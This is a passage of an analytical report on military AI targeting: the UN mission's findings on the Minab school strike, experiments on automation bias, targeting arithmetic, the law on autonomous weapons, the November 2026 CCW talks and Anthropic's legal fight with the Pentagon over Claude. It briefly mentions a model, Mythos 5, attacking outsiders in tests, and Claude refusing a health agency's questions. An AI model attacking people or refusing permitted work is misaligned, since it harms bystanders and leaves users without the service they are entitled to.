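On September 17, a United Nations fact-finding mission reached a firmer conclusion, finding "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and at a sports complex in Lamerd on the same day. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports the mission's finding that the school building was the intended point of impact. The mission did not say that Americans knew it was a school, but it found that they had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The New Republic's *U.N. Finds Trump Likely Committed War Crimes in Iran War* quotes its finding that this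 failure went "beyond mere negligence" because they knew of a substantial risk and acted recklessly. The report is not legally binding. The White House dismissed it, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

The difficult part of the mission's case is what the commanders knew. Bloomberg's sources said that confidence in the military label stayed high at every stage, which sounds like an honest mistake, but CNN's sources said that commanders knew the intelligence was old and went ahead. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it is reckless to know that some records on a list of 1,000 are probably wrong and attack a particular building without doubting its record. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. The Pentagon's interviews would be the best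 evidence of what the commanders knew, but the mission did not have them because the United States did not answer its requests for information.

### What a working cross-check could have caught

Analysts, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target, but apparently from the same wrong record. They could have checked the target against at least four other things:

- the analyst's note from 2019, if the two systems had been connected
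- commercial satellite images, which showed the wall, the entrances and the pitch
- public maps and other open information about schools in Minab
- the age of the record, which should have prompted a new look at the site

A computer could have run all four for every target on the list. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times they would like software to compare targets with services such as Google Maps and pass anything odd to a person. After the strike, Palantir changed Maven so that it can re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to reject the target. The change suggests that the check was technically possible, though it does not prove that Palantir was at fault in February.

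Such a check would produce many false alarms, because armies often put bases near schools and clinics. Suppose that three of 1,000 targets are really schools, and that the software flags all three but also flags 10% of the rest. Analysts would receive about 103 alerts, about 100 of them false. That error rate would be unacceptable in a system that marks people to kill, but here it takes an analyst only an hour to check each alert against recent pictures. Thirteen analysts could work through all the alerts in a day.

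An alert should stop the approval of a target until a named person has looked at current evidence and recorded a decision. It should not remove the target automatically, since Iran could then protect a missile depot by listing it as a primary school. If CNN's sources are right, the Pentagon's platform already had warnings in February, but commanders could approve the targets without resolving them.

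## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Armed forces answer many worries about decision-support systems by pointing out that a person approves every attack. This protects civilians only if that person notices the software's mistakes. Automation bias (trusting the machine too much) makes them less likely to notice. Algorithm aversion (trusting it too little) can be just as deadly, as it was at Kunduz.

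### Why people stop checking

Kahn and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person acts on a machine's wrong advice. One of their examples is the British Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran local branches because faulty accounting software showed money missing. Officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were stealing than that the software was wrong. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Staff who counted on Maven to flag the outdated intelligence on Minab may have made this error.

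People have little reason to keep checking a machine that is usually right. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot driving system and praised it in an email, but admitted he had become so comfortable that he drove past his exits while busy with emails and calls. Experiments show the same pattern. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

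Relying more on a better machine is partly sensible. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes experiments in which people trusted accurate machines more than inaccurate ones. But in such experiments, people typically learn after each decision whether the machine was right. An officer who approves a strike on a building may not find out for months, or ever, who was inside.

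### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how people use such advice in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the five easier rounds they could see enough to work out the answer, while in the five harder ones one of the three features was completely hidden.

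After most answers, the participant received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change the answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, how often they changed their answers depended on their background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think this is because complete beginners distrust AI, people who know a little overestimate it, and people who know a lot judge it better.

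The curve shows who relied on AI without separating people who followed wrong advice from those who improved their answers by following correct advice. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, so the typical participant had little to lose by taking advice.

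In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. To measure mistakes, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
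| Did not change their answer on correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of following wrong advice, in rounds with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the totals include rounds in which the advice was right. The last row corrects for this with a statistical model, and simple arithmetic gives nearly the same result. If half of the cadets' 516 rounds had wrong advice, they followed it in 20 of 258, or about 8%.

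Even these rates include people who had already chosen the wrong answer and so had nothing to change. In practice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%. If each group was as accurate in the timed rounds as in practice, wrong advice led cadets to give up a right answer about one time in ten, and the public about one time in three.

A bigger problem is that most of the 229 "rejections" of correct advice probably came from cadets who already had the right answer and kept it. Four of the nine versions of a round had AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 rounds with advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). The published total is 516, which suggests that the researchers counted all of them, including those in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. The advice was correct in about 258 of these rounds, and the 229 rejections would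 be nearly nine in ten of them. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that people reject correct advice 44% of the time, or that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

Across all rounds, the cadets were hardly more likely to change their answer for an AI (6.5%) than for a human analyst (6.1%). Whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in testing made more difference, with cadets changing their answer 8.5% of the time for the first and 4.6% for the second. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often in this experiment, so the label made cadets put more trust in advice that was no more accurate. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good judgement,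 and soldiers should pay attention to test results in general.

It is unclear why the cadets did better. They had more training in military decisions and knew more about AI, but they were also better at recognising the aircraft. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. The researchers could not adjust for the date, because the public took the survey in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT appeared, and all the cadets took it three years later. Michael Horowitz told Defense One, in *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

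The cadets were students answering a 12-minute survey for a small course bonus, with no lives at risk. The survey could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Its AI was wrong half the time, which makes it a poor model for one that is wrong once in fifty. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people would be less careful with the more reliable AI.

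### Officers, civilians and simulated strikes

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger military experiment, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a more realistic system, a close copy of an AI system that a military uses for targeting. The abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, but that more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

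This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically prefer a machine's advice to a person's, but weaker evidence about whether they catch mistakes. Suppose that officers approve 80% of targets from human analysts and 70% from software. They are more reluctant to trust the software, but they could still be approving 70% of its wrong targets. If explanations make them more willing to approve targets, that helps when the target is right and does harm when it is wrong.

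Civilians in another experiment trusted a machine far too much. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people play drone operators. Each participant saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, and the participant could change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

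| | First experiment (135 people) | Second experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. When it agreed with them, their confidence rose by about 16 percentage points, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. In the second experiment, they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Changing their minds would have been reasonable if that had been true, but they were wrong to assume without evidence that the robot was competent.

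These rates are much higher than the cadets', partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the robot disagreed. The tasks also differed in that a cadet could compare the aircraft with a guide, while the drone players had only a brief memory to rely on. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments in which AI advice made no detectable difference to people's decisions, apparently because they were confident in what they could see for themselves. These results suggest that people rely on a machine most when they cannot check its answer. Lists of suspected fighters are hard to check, so reviewers may rely too heavily on them.

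Longer experience with a machine may not make people more independent of it. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and 30 of the 62 moved towards it. The share was almost the same among cadets with a robot adviser (20 of 41) and those with a human one (10 of 21). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again. A reviewer who follows opposite recommendations within minutes is a weak safeguard, though the experiment cannot show how many errors the cadets would catch, because the choice had no correct answer.

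There is less evidence about serving officers who approve real targets. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what affects their trust in AI for strategic decisions. These officers are closer than cadets to the people who run campaigns, but their answers about trust do not show whether they would notice a wrong entry on a target list.

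Reporting from Israel suggests that some commanders could not have adjusted their trust to the source of their intelligence. According to the NZ Herald, reports to senior leaders did not indicate how intelligence had been obtained, including whether it came from human analysts. We can therefore learn little about how those leaders decided from experiments that label advice as "AI" or "human". The reported 20-second reviews of Lavender's names do not prove automation bias either, because the officers may have been following orders about how much to check. Kahn and colleagues point out that the organisation is at fault when its procedures require staff to trust a system more than it deserves.

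### How many wrong strikes get through

Suppose that software recommends 1,000 targets, that 2% of the entries are wrong, and that reviewers miss half of the wrong ones. Ten wrong strikes remain:

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10

The share that reviewers miss should depend on how much time they have. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every ten minutes spent on a target halves the chance of missing an error, and that the staff have 10,000 minutes in total, or about 167 hours:

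| Targets | Minutes for each | Wrong entries | Share missed | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 40 | 71% | 28 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 200 | 93% | 187 |

Doubling the target list from 1,000 to 2,000 nearly triples the number of wrong strikes, because the list contains twice as many errors and the reviewer has half as much time to find each one. With 10,000 targets, every strike still needs a person's approval, but the reviewer stops only about 13 of the 200 wrong ones.

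Better software would reduce wrong strikes even if it made reviewers careless, unless the army used it to attack many more targets. If 0.2% of 1,000 entries were wrong and reviewers missed 90% of those errors, there would be about two wrong strikes instead of ten. At the same rates, attacking 10,000 targets would result in 18.

That worry is realistic, because faster targeting is one of the main reasons to buy such systems. Shereshevsky is also concerned about targets that the software identifies correctly. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and armies used to leave many alone because they could not find or attack them all. Software that removes this limit could greatly increase the destruction even if it misidentifies no targets.

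Reviewers can also reject too many targets. If they reject 5% of the 980 correct entries in the first example, the army loses 49 lawful targets while preventing ten wrongful strikes. Most commanders should accept that tradeoff for warehouses, but it is much harder to accept for missiles about to hit a city. *Trust but verify*, from Brookings, warns that a lack of trust can slow target approval and affect the outcome of a war.

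### Remedies for over-reliance

The West Point results most directly support training as a remedy, though they do not prove that training caused the difference. Kahn argues that armed forces are well placed to try it because they have far more control over their users' training and procedures than a company has over its customers. A useful exercise would show reviewers the system's actual mistakes and let them find out which ones they missed.

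An army could also keep testing its reviewers on the job by planting known errors in their target lists. Airport security does something similar when software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Planted errors would give reviewers a reason to stay alert when real errors are rare, and would show commanders how many errors reviewers miss. The software would have to remove every planted target before anyone could attack it.

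Training doesn't help reviewers catch a mistake if they have nothing to check it against. Suppose 8 of the 20 wrong entries look correct in the only database the reviewers use. At least 8 wrong strikes will remain, however careful the reviewers are. An independent source, such as a recent photograph or a public map, could expose some of the 8, as it could have at Minab. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* notes that the laws of war already require attackers to take precautions to verify that a target is military.

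Forced justification requires reviewers to think before they agree. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such methods reduced overtrust in an AI that helped people plan healthy meals. But their own participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed their answer when the robot disagreed. A stricter rule would make reviewers write down one piece of evidence for each target from a source other than the software. At five minutes per target, this would add 83 hours of work to a list of 1,000, and staff with a deadline would be tempted to paste in the same sentence each time.

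Written explanations from the software are a weaker safeguard than independent checking. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the best designs got people to verify the machine's output for themselves, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust.

In the invented example, slowing the tempo prevents the most wrong strikes. Cutting the list from 1,000 targets to 500 prevents three-quarters of them without changing the software or the staff. It also gives an air force time to learn from its first mistakes, but the enemy may use that time to move or attack. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that last-minute human overrides are the least reliable way to fix a system's errors, because people make them with little time and incomplete information. This is a good reason to do most of the checking before a campaign begins. It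 is also a reason to set different deadlines for different targets, since a mobile missile launcher may be gone within an hour but a building will still be there the next day.

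## Rules on human control, 2012 to 2026

The laws of war place duties on the people who plan, approve and carry out attacks. They do not mention autonomous weapons or limit how many mistakes a weapon may make. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that these duties apply to autonomous weapons too. Governments mostly accept this, but they disagree about whether the duties are enough.

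### What the law requires when a machine errs

The rule of distinction forbids attacks aimed at civilians and indiscriminate attacks, such as those with a weapon that nobody can direct at a particular military target. A commander whose weapon hits a civilian bus by mistake has not necessarily broken this rule, because lawyers judge the decision to attack by what the commander knew, or should have known, at the time.

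Suppose a commander has 50 autonomous drones that recognise the tractors an army uses to tow artillery. In tests on open steppe, 2% of their attacks hit something civilian, so the commander should expect about one wrongful attack there. In a farming district, where similar tractors pull ploughs, the share might be 40%, or 20 wrongful attacks. Sending the same drones to the farming district would probably be indiscriminate.

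The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires attackers, when in doubt, to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a school is not in military use. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law of war manual in 2023. Neither text specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption.

Proportionality, the weighing of expected civilian harm against military advantage, usually concerns people near a lawful target, and it is hard to apply to mistaken identity. If software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, attacking the bus brings no military advantage to weigh. A commander could instead apply the test to the whole mission and ask whether destroying 49 artillery tractors justifies one probable attack on civilians, but the law does not specify how much military advantage justifies a given amount of civilian harm.

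The duty to take precautions covers machine errors most directly. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Nobody can call off a drone that has lost its radio link, so its user must check more before launch or choose a weapon with a shorter flight. The UN mission's finding about the school in Minab rested on this duty. Lack of time for more checks is a weak defence for a staff that chose to hit 1,000 targets in a day.

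A state can break these rules without anyone committing a crime, which is the legal side of the responsibility gap.

### The Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. In 2018 American diplomats explained that no single level suits every weapon, and that the phrase refers to decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander who chooses where and when a drone swarm attacks, and which type of tank it targets, may therefore have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody sees the individual tanks.

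The directive requires testing to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. Testing must also show that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development starts, and a slightly different group of three must approve them before troops receive them. Some systems are exempt from this review, including weapons that attack only what an operator has selected, and supervised weapons that defend ships and bases and do not target people. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

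The 2023 revision kept this structure, added the Pentagon's principles for the ethical use of AI and created a working group to advise the reviewers. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive and, until 2029, to report regularly on approvals and waivers.

The testing rules address several of the failures in earlier sections. A realistic test of Patriot, for example, might have run the battery for 100 hours. But the directive covers only weapons, not decision-support systems. Software that ranks 1,000 buildings for people to approve therefore doesn't need the two rounds of approval by senior officials required for a drone that would pick one truck by itself. The directive is also internal policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress.

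### Rival meanings of meaningful human control

Critics of the directive wanted a stricter standard than "appropriate" judgment. In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed "meaningful human control", and many governments took up the phrase without agreeing on its meaning.

The simplest rule on human control requires a person to approve each attack. It is easy to state and to write into a contract, but it would prohibit using a Phalanx in automatic mode, and no crew could do the weapon's job by hand.

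Other supporters say people control a weapon if they understand how it behaves and limit its targets, area and running time in advance, so that they can foresee roughly what it will do. This definition allows the Phalanx, and it does not rule out ordinary artillery, whose gunners often cannot see whom they hit. Its weakness is that "roughly" is imprecise. Someone could claim to control a weapon that runs for a day across a whole province, though that hardly limits it in the way that one square kilometre for ten minutes does.

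The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control in 2018. "Tracking" means the system responds to the reasons people would have for attacking or holding back, such as the arrival of civilians. "Tracing" means at least one person in the chain of design and use understands the system and can answer for the result. The conditions apply to any mixture of people and machines, including decision-support software, but are hard for an inspector to verify.

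The three versions give different results for the same cases:

| Case | A person approves each attack | People set limits in advance | Tracking and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode, far from airliners | No control | Control | Control, if the crew understands its limits |
| Harpy searching a large area for hours | No control | Doubtful | Doubtful, since it does not respond to civilians near a radar |
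| Officer approves a suspect's name in 20 seconds | Control | Control only over where and when to strike | Probably no control |

A treaty whose only requirement was that a person approve each attack would forbid the Phalanx, an automatic gun that has protected ships, but permit the 20-second reviews that officers described for strikes in Gaza.

### The Red Cross proposal

In 2021, the ICRC proposed more concrete rules to states. They would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to target people. They would restrict all others by type of target, area, duration and number of attacks, keep them away from places where civilians are present, and require supervision by people who can step in. The ICRC repeated its call for both bans in November 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*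 (2026).

The ban on targeting people has a practical basis as well as a moral one. A tank remains a military object whatever its crew is thinking, but a person can become or cease to be a lawful target within moments, and a weapon that matches sensor data to a target profile cannot reliably detect the change. Arkin would object that the ban would also forbid a future machine that might recognise a surrender better than a frightened soldier does. That is a real drawback, though it is hypothetical for now.

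The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply, because predictability is a matter of degree and depends on the weapon's surroundings. The clearest case for the ICRC is a weapon that keeps learning after activation, since earlier tests no longer show how it will behave.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants similar bans. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the coalition argued that states should act before armies come to depend on these weapons. The UN human rights office added that armed groups and criminals could get hold of weapons that target people. A treaty would not bind criminals, but it could reduce production of such weapons, leaving fewer to steal.

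None of these rules would have changed much about the strike on Minab or the lists in Gaza, since people approved those attacks.

### The case against a treaty

The United States has argued for years that existing law is sufficient, that nobody can precisely define the weapons to be banned while the technology is still changing, and that autonomy may reduce civilian deaths. Russia also considers existing law sufficient. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that both countries prefer open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

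The argument from civilian deaths is good against a total ban but much weaker against the ICRC's proposal, which would leave automatic defences and limited attacks on military equipment legal. If existing law is sufficient, as some claim, because it already forbids unpredictable weapons, then an explicit treaty ban on them should place very few new limits on its members.

A better objection is that the rules would be hard to enforce. A drone that waits for a pilot's approval before attacking can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the need for approval. Inspectors would have to examine the code of weapons that armies keep secret, so a country that obeyed the rules could face one that cheated.

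Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons can point to the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which most armies have respected without inspections. But autonomous drones may be very important to winning a war, which blinding lasers never were. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines gives supporters less encouragement. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and five European members decided to leave after Russia invaded Ukraine. States seem more likely to keep such bans when they do not expect to need the weapon.

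### The Geneva conference, November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on specific weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They last agreed on a new protocol in 2003.

In 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that support for negotiating on that draft grew from 42 countries in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. The experts agreed on a final report in September 2026, though Løvold considers it heavily watered down.

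Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The proposal listed no bans of its own. On October 29, 163 countries in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution urging the CCW to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine countries abstained.

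The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, because the resolution called for "an instrument" and left open whether it would be binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, a Swiss report (Ziegler, 2026), puts the number of countries that wanted binding rules at nearly 100. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing The Guardian, puts it at more than 100 and lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, even though few armies have more to gain from autonomous drones.

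The conference opened in Geneva on November 16 and ended before dawn on November 21. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker:

| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
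| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | Elaborate an instrument |

Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind and objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". The United States also opposed a binding agreement. Løvold's account is a campaigner's description of a defeat, but the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

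Under the final text, the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and noted that a binding treaty was still possible. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the campaigner Beatrice Fihn called the agreement "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Nakamitsu is right that the members have gone further than before, since their previous task was to write only elements of an instrument. But Russia or the United States can still block the instrument in 2028, and the text gives neither country a reason to change its position.

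Countries that want binding rules could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as countries did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would probably get stronger rules. Those rules would not bind the countries that voted no, which include some of the main developers and users of these weapons, but the rules could still influence companies and allies.

### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's response

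In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit by contract how the American military used its AI model Claude, which American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

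In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. In a public statement, he wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

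That claim is about current language models, so it has little bearing on a Phalanx or a Harpy, which do not use them. The unstable answers in the nuclear experiments and the attacks on outsiders by Anthropic's own Mythos 5 support it fairly well, though none of those tests took place on a battlefield.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, argued that the law already limits the armed forces and that a supplier should have no veto over lawful uses of its product. In January 2026 he ordered officials to include the phrase "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services. Since no American law forbids autonomous weapons as such, the phrase would allow the use of AI in them.

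Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Claude was still part of the Maven Smart System when the United States attacked Iran on February 28. The disputed restriction probably did not apply to the attack, because people approved the targets.

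On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results:

| | Federal district court in California, August 27 | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), September 25 |
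|---|---|---|
| Whose interference the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Risk from Claude | No greater than from other opaque models | Enough to justify excluding it |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

The different wording of the two laws explains much of this. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge thought both laws require malicious intent. The majority disagreed and found it reasonable to worry that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

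The courts also read the evidence differently. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after delivery. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit still found a risk, because the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. The D.C. Circuit also gave weight to an incident in which Claude had refused some questions from a health agency. The California court gave the incident little weight, since the agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic had worked with the agency on a fix. According to Steptoe, the government also had evidence that Anthropic had told it a possible operation would break the terms of use, but Amodei had written that the company never objected to particular operations. The two statements are hard to reconcile without knowing what the operation was.

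Amodei said Claude should not run weapons by itself because it is unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas gave the same reason why the Pentagon might not want Claude at all, saying that "the model is still unpredictable". The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models, so if unpredictability justifies excluding one supplier, it applies equally to the Pentagon's other suppliers of language models.

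In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the California court's injunction blocks one designation, but the other remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts.

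### Supplier or elected government?

The best argument for letting suppliers set limits is that they know their products' weaknesses. Anthropic trains and tests Claude, and sees failures that a customer may not discover until an operation goes wrong. A private company can also normally choose what to sell. The California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers too, but objected to a punishment that went far beyond ending a contract.

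The argument for the government starts from accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticise the military or decline its business, but that a supplier of essential AI should not keep control over its lawful uses. Thayer writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, but the argument applies whoever is president. A company that can forbid autonomous attacks can also forbid a missile defence that would save a city, and its executives may be wrong in either case.

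A company may also know how its product fails without knowing whether a risk is worth taking. An aircraft's maker sets the speed above which the wings may break, but a pilot may sensibly exceed it to escape a missile. By this reasoning, Anthropic should report how unreliable Claude is, and commanders should decide what to do about it. The comparison works less well when most of the people at risk are foreign civilians, who have no vote and did not choose to take the risk.

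The government's claim to democratic authority is also weaker than it appears. Voters cannot judge secret uses of a model, and under "all lawful uses" the executive decides what is lawful in an area where Congress has passed few specific rules. Congress could settle this with a law on autonomous weapons, which would bind every supplier and every defence secretary, whereas a contract binds only the company that signs it. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and the aircraft company that Wiener turned down could likewise get his report elsewhere.

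*Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The majority said the Pentagon had acted because of a refused contract term, not the company's public warnings. That distinction may not reassure other suppliers. If they expect to lose business by admitting that a model is unreliable, they have a reason to withhold poor test results, and commanders would then know less about the systems they are asked to trust.
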